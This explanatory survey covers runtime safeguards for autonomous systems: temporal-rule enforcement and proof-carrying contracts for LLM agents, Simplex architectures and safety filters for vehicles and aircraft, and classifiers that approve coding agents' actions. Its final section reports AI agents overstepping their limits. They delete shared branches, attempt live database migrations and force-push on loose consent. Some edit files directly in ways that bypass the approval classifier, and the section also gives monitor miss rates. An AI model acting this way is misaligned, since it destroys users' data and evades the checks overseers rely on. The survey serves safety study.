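Many rules for software agents concern the order of events. For example, a shop may require its customer service agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues developed a language called Agent-C for such rules in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). In Agent-C, the shop's rule requires an earlier identity check that succeeded and identified the order's owner. Before each action, a program that solves logical formulas tests whether the action would break a rule, given the agent's earlier actions and their results. If it would, the language model has to generate a different action.

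In simulated retail and airline tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time by itself and 100% with Agent-C. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the figure rose from 83.7% to 100%. The share of tasks completed successfully also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. But Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the rules, so some of the gain may come from tasks that the agents had previously completed by breaking a rule. A company that counted every finished task, whether or not the agent followed the rules, might see a smaller gain or a loss.

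The method of enforcement also affects how many tasks agents complete. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, agents completed 25.5% of the retail tasks with no safeguard, 53.3% with Agent-C, and 9.6% with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge compliance.

Agent-C's rules apply to one agent at a time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents Forge, whose rules can follow data from one agent to another. Without such rules, one agent could read a confidential file and pass its contents to a second agent whose own trace showed no violation.

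### Proofs attached to actions

A monitor has to determine whether an action is acceptable, so it can enforce only rules that it can evaluate quickly. Another approach requires whoever proposes the action to show that it is acceptable. In *proof-carrying code*, which Necula introduced in 1997, a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking each step is routine, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the program's author.

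Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, extend this to single actions by AI agents. Their running example is a travel agency's agent that books a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. A gatekeeper program called the Airlock controls the tools for booking and sending. For each action, the Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove:

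for every state *s*′, if *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), then *C*(*s*′).

Here *s* is the current state and *i* is the input to the tool, such as a hotel and a price. *D* is a model of the tool that lists every state the action could bring about, and *C* is the contract. The statement must hold for every current state that fits what the agent can see. Suppose the agent has already committed 900 euros and tries to book a hotel for 1,050 euros, with a fee of up to 60 euros. The total could reach 2,010 euros, so the statement is false and no valid proof exists. The Airlock blocks the booking, and the agent has to find something cheaper.

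The family doesn't have to set a limit for each payment or foresee the agent's plan. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract holds throughout the run even if the agent is malicious, as long as the proof checker, the Airlock and the models of the tools are correct. If the model of the booking tool omitted the fee, the agent could prove that it was staying within the budget and still overspend. The theorem also doesn't cover the method's false alarm rate, which would be how often an agent fails to find a proof for a harmless action.

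Some clauses, such as one requiring that a hotel suit a family, can't be written as formulas. For these, the parties agree in advance on an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and accept its verdict as true. The agent can then prove that the model gave the hotel an 8, but this shows that the hotel suits the family only if the model's judgment is sound.

### "Do what the user would have wanted"

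Most people would want an agent to do what its user would have wanted, but nobody has managed to write that as a rule for a monitor. A monitor decides from the trace, which doesn't contain the user's wishes. If agents at two companies delete an old database through exactly the same sequence of events, any rule about those events has to treat both deletions alike, even if only one owner wanted the database deleted.

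Designers can get closer to the user's wishes in several ways, each with a drawback. They can make the agent ask the owner before deleting anything. The owner's approval is an event, so a monitor can require it, but the value of this check depends on how carefully the owner reads each request. They can let an AI model guess what the user wants, and accept its errors. Or they can enforce a stricter rule that they can write, such as "never delete a database." Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one it implies, but may forbid acceptable runs.

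Precise rules also miss harm that depends on what an action means. An agent with permission to edit a program can insert a malicious line without sending data anywhere or touching a protected file. Sistla and colleagues found that judging 28.2% of the runs in one of their collections and 22.1% in the other required understanding the content, which no formal monitor can do.

Even ordinary policies take a long time to write. According to Sistla and colleagues, security experts needed about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a system of access rules for Linux. Language models can speed this up. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates a company's written policies, such as an airline's cancellation terms, into formal rules. A separate step validates the rules before agents use them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026)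 reports that rules translated by a language model covered substantially more of a medical benchmark's written requirements than earlier hand-coded rules.

Greater coverage doesn't guarantee a correct translation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking that machine-written specifications don't contradict themselves, that each rule corresponds to a real requirement, and that the rules fit the system's observed behavior. None of these checks would detect a requirement that nobody wrote down.

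### Wrong monitor or wrong specification

When harm occurs despite a monitor, an investigator can compare the trace with the written rule by hand. The fault is in the monitor if the rule forbids what happened, and in the specification if the rule permits it, since even a perfect monitor would then have made the same decision. At PocketOS the fault was in the specification, because the cloud provider's interface correctly applied its rule that anyone with a valid token could delete a volume.

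A rule's protection also depends on how its terms are defined. Schneider points out that "no message after reading a file" protects the file only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. If it misses one, the data can still get out, even though the rule looks right and the monitor applies it correctly to the events it receives.

Engineers can test a monitor by comparing its decisions with ones known to be correct. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether this way, generating random chains of file operations and carrying them out with many different commands. This and other testing exposed bugs, which they fixed.

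A specification is correct if it matches what its writers meant, so there is no independent answer to check it against. Schneider suggests deriving consequences from the rules and trying them on scenarios to look for surprises. Sistla and colleagues did a version of this for their 24-rule policy. They wrote seven simpler guarantees, such as "secret data never leaves the local machine," and used a proof checker to confirm that the rules imply them for runs of any length. People can judge seven short statements more easily than 24 rules with exceptions. But the proof assumes that files are labeled correctly, so it doesn't cover a secret file that nobody labeled secret.

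## The Simplex architecture and safety filters

The Simplex architecture is designed to make sure that a backup controller takes over a moving vehicle while there is still time to save it.

### From factory upgrades to airliners

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade software in machinery that was too expensive to stop. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve a product's yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left the company, and the last attempt to change the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

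The standard practice was to run copies of one program on redundant computers and follow the majority, but this didn't solve the problem because identical copies contain identical bugs. Voting also hindered upgrades. An upgrade to a minority of the computers had no effect because the others outvoted them, and if engineers upgraded the majority, a bug in the new software made the whole system fail.

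Sha and colleagues proposed a system that lets the programs disagree and checks what the program in charge is doing to the machinery, rather than comparing the programs' outputs. New software can run the machinery as long as the machinery stays within normal operating conditions. If it doesn't, a simpler trusted program takes over. For a demonstration, the researchers had a personal computer balance an upright pendulum and invited the audience to edit the control software while it ran, including by inserting any bug they liked. According to the researchers, the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

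Sha gave the principle its best-known form in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity." Sha later explained it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The fast program can rearrange the list but can't add, remove or change an item, and a simple check confirms that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program has bugs.

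A flight computer can't check a steering command in this way, because there may be no single correct command to compare it with. It can check whether the aircraft would still be recoverable after carrying the command out. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller is based on the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had more than 25 years of use behind them. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

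### Why the untrusted controller can be wrong

A Simplex system has three parts. The untrusted controller proposes a command, and the backup controller has a safe command ready. A *decision module*, which is a runtime monitor with a switch, predicts where the proposed command would lead and chooses between the two commands.

The decision module's choice depends on the *safe set*, the states from which the backup controller can still prevent every forbidden outcome. Suppose the system starts in the safe set. If the proposed command would keep it there, the module lets the command through. Otherwise it uses the backup's command, which keeps the system in the safe set by definition. Either way, the system is in the safe set at the next step, where the same reasoning applies.

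This argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so that controller could be a neural network, a random number generator or a person. One of Sha's examples is a patient who can press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification each time they change the untrusted controller. They still want some confidence in that controller, and treat the backup as an addition to it.

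The argument holds only if the backup works, the prediction is right, the decision module finishes in time, and the untrusted software can't interfere with the trusted parts. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran the trusted and untrusted software on one chip but in separate virtual machines. In their pendulum system, the trusted side read the sensors and drove the motor, while a neural network on the other side could only send suggestions. The trusted side also checked that fresh suggestions kept arriving, so that it could take over if the network fell behind.

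### The braking calculation

A system can be outside the safe set even if it hasn't broken any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash.

Take a vehicle driving toward a wall at 10 meters per second (36 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second every second. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop, so it is in the safe set if the wall is at least 10 meters away. The decision module has to act before the distance shrinks to 10 meters, though, because it makes a decision only every 0.1 seconds. Until the next one, the untrusted controller might accelerate by as much as 2 meters per second every second (2 m/s²). In that case:

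- the vehicle travels 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 meters before the next decision;
- its speed rises to 10.2 meters per second;
- it then needs 10.2² / (2 × 5) = 10.404 meters to stop.

The decision module can leave the untrusted controller in charge only if the wall is at least 1.01 + 10.404 = 11.414 meters away, or 11.42 meters rounded up.

| Distance to the wall at 10 m/s | Has the vehicle hit the wall? | Can the brakes still prevent a crash? | Can the untrusted controller keep control for another 0.1 seconds? |
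|---|---|---|---|
| 9 meters | No | No | No |
| 11 meters | No | Yes | No |
| 12 meters | No | Yes | Yes |

Sensor errors increase the required distance. If the distance sensor can overstate the distance by 0.5 meters, it has to show at least 11.92 meters. An error in measured speed can matter more, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If the vehicle might be going 0.5 meters per second faster than measured, the required distance rises by about 1.1 meters, to 12.51 meters, even with a perfect distance sensor.

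The shield for the car on the grid used the same reasoning, but there the speed and distance were whole numbers and a computer could go through every state.

### Changing a command as little as possible

At 11.2 meters from the wall, this decision module would brake at full force even if the untrusted controller commanded the vehicle only to hold its speed. Holding speed would be safe, because the vehicle would be 10.2 meters from the wall at the next decision and could stop in 10 meters. A *safety filter* avoids this unnecessary braking by changing the command only as much as safety requires.

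Many filters use a *control barrier function*, written *h*(*x*). This is a number calculated from the system's state *x* that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the vehicle, a suitable function is

*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*b*),

where *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *b* the braking rate. It gives the distance that would be left over if the vehicle braked now. At 11.2 meters and 10 meters per second, *h* is 1.2 meters.

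The filter permits a command only if

d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0.

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin *h* would change under the command. The engineer chooses the function α, which is zero when *h* is zero and rises as *h* rises. The condition limits how fast the margin can shrink. This limit falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero when no margin is left.

Among the permitted commands, the filter chooses the one closest to the command that the untrusted controller wanted:

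minimize ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² over all possible commands *u*, subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0.

The desired command is *u*_des, and the double bars denote the size of the difference between the two commands. If the desired command already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

For the vehicle, the command is an acceleration *a*. The distance to the wall shrinks at rate *v*, while the stopping distance grows at rate *va*/*b*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*). With α(*h*) = 10*h*, the condition at 11.2 meters becomes

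−10(1 + *a*/5) + 12 ≥ 0,

which permits an acceleration of up to 1.0 m/s².

This formula assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously. A real filter might hold each command for 0.1 seconds, and at 1.0 m/s² the vehicle would end that period with about 6 millimeters too little room to stop. Calculating the limit from the vehicle's position and speed at the end of the period gives 0.97 m/s². If the untrusted controller commands 2 m/s², the filter reduces this to 0.97 m/s², whereas the simple switch would have braked at 5 m/s².

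The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(*h*) = 10*h*, it first limits a request to accelerate at 2 m/s² when the wall is 11.4 meters away. With α(*h*) = *h*, it does so at 24 meters, and by 11.2 meters it would require the vehicle to brake at 4.4 m/s². The vehicle avoids the wall in both cases, but a passenger may prefer the earlier, more gradual slowdown.

Finding a suitable *h* is usually the hard part. Distance alone wouldn't work, because pressing the accelerator changes the speed immediately and the distance only afterwards. The command wouldn't appear in d*h*/d*t*, so the filter couldn't change d*h*/d*t* by adjusting the command. There must also always be a physically possible command that meets the condition. In this example, full braking always does, because it keeps *h* constant.

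Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, prefer switching controllers over filtering commands on small computers with strict deadlines. They argue that for some systems nobody can guarantee the filter will finish in time, and that conflicting limits may leave it without any permitted command. They also warn of *chattering*, in which small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set rapidly turn the filter on and off, wearing out the machinery.

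Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, count smoothness as an advantage of filters and associate chattering with switches. The two papers may concern different conditions. A filter's output is smooth in the mathematical model, but real measurements are noisy. Hobbs and colleagues agree that a filter can fail to find a permitted command, and recommend having a backup controller ready for that case.

### Checking an escape route during operation

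The safe set for a car and a wall fits in one formula. For an aircraft over mountains, nobody may be able to write such a formula, but a computer can still test one state at a time by simulating the backup maneuver:

1. It predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup controller from that state.
3. It lets the command through only if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere the system can stay safely, such as at a standstill.

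This method works well in changing surroundings because the computer only has to update the simulation. However, its predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

The original Simplex design requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup controller works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. At each step, the backup controller proposes a whole plan, starting with the untrusted controller's command, and the decision module simulates it. If the plan would keep the system safe indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed. The design tolerates mistakes by both controllers because the system always has a plan that the module has already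 checked.

A decision module could guarantee safety by rejecting every new plan, but that would make the untrusted controller useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved in a second theorem that the untrusted controller stays in charge throughout if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the backup controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

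The researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that flew toward each other across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep all aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the minimum separation was 5,342 feet under the networks alone and 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex, so the networks pushed the aircraft much further off course than safety required. In a test with 15 aircraft, Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

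The simulation could be too slow in practice. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A slow check wouldn't cause a collision, because the aircraft would follow the stored plan, but it could keep the untrusted controller from regaining control.

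The decision module also needs a rule for returning control after an emergency. If it returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the untrusted controller may repeat its mistake, and the system can switch back and forth between the two controllers. For their pendulum, Nesti and colleagues used a measure of instability that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe set. The backup took over at 1 and kept control until the measure fell to 0.1. They also built a wheeled robot with a stricter rule, under which a person had to acknowledge an emergency stop before the neural network could drive again.

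Neural Simplex, which Phan and colleagues introduced in 2020, retrains the neural network during operation to make such emergencies less frequent. Unlike Black-Box Simplex, it needs a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance.

### A system that flies F-16s away from the ground

Auto GCAS, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that saved the unconscious F-16 student, works like a Simplex design in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. The rescue took place over Arizona in May 2016, less than two years after the system entered service. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet lost more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A cockpit alarm called "altitude, altitude" just before 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000, but the student couldn't respond. The system recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

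The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take if it started its recovery maneuver now. On the F-16, this maneuver is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. The system starts the maneuver when the predicted path meets the mapped terrain plus a safety buffer, which means the jet is about to leave the safe set. Low altitude or a steep dive doesn't trigger the maneuver by itself, since fighter pilots fly low and dive on purpose. Using a single maneuver lets engineers verify it in advance. Pilots also trusted the system more because the maneuver matched their training.

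The designers ranked preventing collisions last among their three requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refueling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a component it relies on has failed. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. These rules leave pilots unprotected in some situations, but pilots lose all protection if they switch off a system that annoys them. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably be enough to prompt that.

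To find out when an automatic recovery would feel like interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers count a recovery as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work.

A warning has to come earlier than an automatic recovery, because a conscious pilot needs time to hear it, understand it and respond. The student's jet was losing about 900 feet per second, so allowing two seconds for a reaction would have meant sounding the alarm 1,800 feet higher. An earlier alarm will also sound more often for pilots who were about to pull up anyway. An automatic recovery can start after the point where an alert pilot would have acted, so the pilot is more likely to need help.

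The 13 rescues that Lockheed Martin counts happened in service rather than in trials, so they are stronger evidence than any simulation. But they don't provide a detection rate, because the count leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent.

### When the model is wrong

The guarantees apply to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose the decision module uses a braking rate of 5 m/s², but the actual rate on a wet road is 4 m/s², or 20% lower. At 11.42 meters from the wall, the module leaves the untrusted controller in charge for another 0.1 seconds, and the vehicle accelerates. Even if it then brakes at full force, it hits the wall at about 4.6 meters per second, 45% of its speed when braking began.

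Engineers can allow for such errors by giving the model a range of values instead of a single one. The decision module then predicts every state that could result and checks that all of them are safe. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots, and the calculation took no more than about two milliseconds. A wider range protects against larger errors but also makes the module intervene sooner. If the vehicle's designers always assumed braking of only 4 m/s², the required distance on a dry road would rise from 11.42 to 14.02 meters.

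Nesti and colleagues explain that a decision module should predict the next state before it accepts a command, because one bad command could put the pendulum beyond recovery. Their monitor, however, checked only the current state. They skipped the prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the safe set was cautious, and the problem never came up in their experiments. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and tested states at the edge of the estimated safe set. The backup recovered from all of them, though they acknowledge that testing a sample of states can't guarantee safety. Skipping the prediction would be harder to justify in an aircraft, where a failure could do much more harm than a fallen pendulum.

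### When the system misses what is there

The braking calculation needs the distance to the wall, so it is useless if the vehicle hasn't detected the wall. Many self-driving systems use neural networks to recognize obstacles. If the decision module relies on the same network, it will miss any obstacle the network misses.

Perception Simplex addresses this with a second, simpler detector. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and an algorithm without machine learning. Its designers worked out which obstacles it is certain to detect. More distant obstacles have to be taller to be certain of detection, which limits how fast the vehicle can safely go. If the detector were guaranteed to detect a low obstacle only within 30 meters, the vehicle in the example would have to stay below about 16.6 meters per second (60 km/h). When the lidar detector finds a dangerous obstacle that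 the neural network has missed, the vehicle brakes to a stop.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested this design in a driving simulator. They made the driving network behave as if the road were empty, then placed an obstacle in the vehicle's lane. With the network alone, the vehicle crashed in all ten runs. With the lidar detector, it never crashed, but it also never finished the route because each run ended when it stopped.

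In a second test, the obstacle stood in the next lane and posed no danger. Perception Simplex often braked anyway and finished only one run in ten. Synergistic Simplex, the researchers' improved version, also uses the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. If an obstacle is in the next lane, the vehicle only eases off the accelerator. Synergistic Simplex finished seven of ten runs, still without a crash.

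Synergistic Simplex lets the trusted part of a system rely on information from the untrusted part, which the usual rule forbids. Bansal and colleagues proved that the original guarantee still holds if that information comes from a function independent of the one being checked, meaning that neither supplies information to the other. They argue that a self-driving car has to find its lane correctly in any case, just as its brakes have to work. But if the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the vehicle may treat an obstacle straight ahead as if it were in the next lane. They calculated that the risk can then be higher than with Perception Simplex. In the experiment, both estimates came from the same network, so a single cause such as glare could plausibly make both wrong.

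Their guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and the obstacles don't move. It still applies to obstacles moving away from the vehicle, but not to ones that cross its path. It therefore wouldn't cover a situation like the one in which Uber's test car killed a woman crossing the road.

A faulty sensor can also make the backup dangerous. If an F-16's navigation system gave the wrong orientation, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, other monitors check Auto GCAS's equipment and inputs, and the automatic recovery stays off if they find a failure.

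### When there is no safe place to stop

A backup maneuver has to end in a state where the system can remain safe. A car can stop at the side of the road, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so engineers can have it fly in a circle. Mehmood and colleagues started their simulated F-16s with a plan to fly in separate circles forever. A real aircraft would run out of fuel, so circling only gives people time to intervene.

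Stopping can be dangerous even for a car, which may be hit from behind if it halts in a fast lane to avoid an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues therefore also tried having the trusted part send the obstacle's location to the untrusted system and request a new plan. The trusted part brakes only if that plan is unsafe too. In a separate simulation, the vehicle finished 29 of 39 runs despite an obstacle in its lane, because it sometimes began to change lanes early enough. This approach wouldn't work for the driving network in their main experiment, which can't take such instructions.

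An aircraft may face two dangers at once that call for opposite maneuvers, for example when it is flying low and about to collide with another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. One is an integrated system that looks for a maneuver to avoid both the other aircraft and the ground, but it takes much more time and money to develop. The other uses a separate monitor for each danger and responds to the most urgent danger first. Separate monitors are easier to verify and upgrade, but the aircraft might cross into forbidden airspace while it avoids the ground.

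### The cost of caution

Engineers often underestimate the safe set because they can count only the states they have proved safe, and the backup then takes over when it doesn't need to. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating safe regions for different operating conditions in advance and using the one that fits the current situation. Their decision module can also choose among several backup controllers. They tested it in simulations and on a real robot that followed a path, and it kept the robot safe when they introduced faults. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available.

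Nesti and colleagues reduced needless stops by accepting smaller margins. Their wheeled robot had to drive through a corridor about two meters wide, where large safety zones at its sides would have stopped it constantly. They kept those zones small because the neural network normally couldn't drive faster than 1 meter per second. The zone in front had to be larger, and they tested it at the robot's top speed of about 3 meters per second. The side zones are therefore safe only as long as the speed limit holds, so part of the safety argument depends on the untrusted controller.

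A vehicle can also fail its mission without leaving the safe set. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated vehicles faulty orders that made them skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up the resources they needed to finish. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The vehicles completed 44% of their missions, the same share as with no monitor.

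Tsai and Hariri then tested a monitor that also predicted whether each order would leave the mission achievable. The vehicles completed 73% of their missions, and the share of runs in which they entered a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%. The researchers had designed the monitor to look for the kinds of faults they introduced, so it might help less with faults nobody had anticipated.

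## AI models that approve actions in place of a person

A Simplex decision module can calculate whether a vehicle will still be able to stop, but nobody has a formula for whether a coding agent should delete a branch of a company's code. That depends on what the command will do and whether the user wanted it, and a formal monitor can't work out the user's wishes from a trace. An action classifier uses a language model to judge both.

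### How Claude Code's classifier works

Anthropic tuned its version, called auto mode, mainly to catch two kinds of error: an agent taking more initiative than the user wanted, and an agent misjudging how far the effects of an action reach. In one incident the company logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server. In another, an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database.

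In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, most actions never reach the classifier:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and commands that the user has permitted in advance. The software suspends very broad permissions, such as one for all Python scripts, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Another rule allows edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control.
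3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier's first stage. A language model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to lean toward blocking.
4. If the first stage blocks the action, the second stage gives the same model the same material and has it reason step by step before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved. It left out the outputs because attackers can plant instructions in files and web pages. In tests, adding both made the classifier worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things that users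 had plainly asked for.

Because the classifier doesn't see tool outputs, it can't always tell where the agent got a detail. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

After a refusal, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

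### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first stage blocked, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. These figures imply that it released about 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed and 11% of the overstepping ones.

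An agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 refusals after about 235 actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Fewer refusals matter because users who are interrupted too often may turn the checks off. But at the invented approval gate's costs of $50,000 for a harmful action and $5 for a wrong refusal, the second stage is worth having only if fewer than about one action in 13,000 is harmful.

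The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, nine of which make up the 17%, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so they leave out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier receives, so the classifier may do worse on new cases.

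### Remarks mistaken for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR," meaning a pull request, and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user's request concerns the same work but doesn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the next one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

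Anthropic's current documentation sets more specific rules for consent than before. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "You can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. An approval normally covers one action. These rules address the classifier's most common miss, but the documentation gives no new miss rate, so it's unclear how reliably the classifier applies them.

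### What has changed since March

Auto mode was optional in March and is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. The default classifier has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. The classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved changes, a list of the files at risk. Claude Code produces that list itself, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of which files are at risk.

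The default rules block the deletion of any data store that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. A classifier that applied this rule correctly would have stopped a deletion like the one at PocketOS. The software also blocks an action if the classifier returns no decision. Anthropic designed the classifier to block some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, even if the user approves them. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

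The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks, then tested it again after Anthropic improved it. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so neither rate applies to normal use.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results from an independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits weren't. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Part of the reason was that 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often edited the underlying files instead, with the same effect. Schneider's warning that a monitor has to recognize every way of sending a message applies here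 too.

Even among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their result differs from Anthropic's 17% because they made their tasks deliberately ambiguous. They ran the test by early April, before the later changes, but the rule that lets most project edits skip the classifier is still in place.

### Harm in real sessions

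In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, 6.3% involved serious unrequested harm under manual approval and 2.4% under the classifier. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7, but the gap between the two groups also appeared at every other level Anthropic tested.

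The gap could come entirely from the safety systems flagging more sessions in one mode than in the other. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the risk was the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Auto mode allows longer stretches of work, which offer more to flag but also more chances to do harm, so the bias could go either way.

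The grading model may also repeat the classifier's mistakes, because it had to judge how explicitly the user had asked for an action, which is where the classifier most often goes wrong. If both models read "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, the grader will record the harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. A lenient grader would also miss some harm under manual approval, but probably less, because those actions went ahead after a person approved them, not because a model misread the user. Human graders could check a random sample of sessions without knowing which approval mode was used, though the sample would have to be large because serious harm is rare.

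### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It needs permission to do anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review turned on, a second Codex agent decides whether to grant that permission in place of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use of auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

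| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the model's review | Read-only tools, most edits in the project folder, commands allowed by rule | Whatever the sandbox and fixed rules allow |
| What the reviewing model receives | The user's messages, the agent's commands and selected facts from the software | The user's messages, the agent's commands and visible messages, and command outputs |
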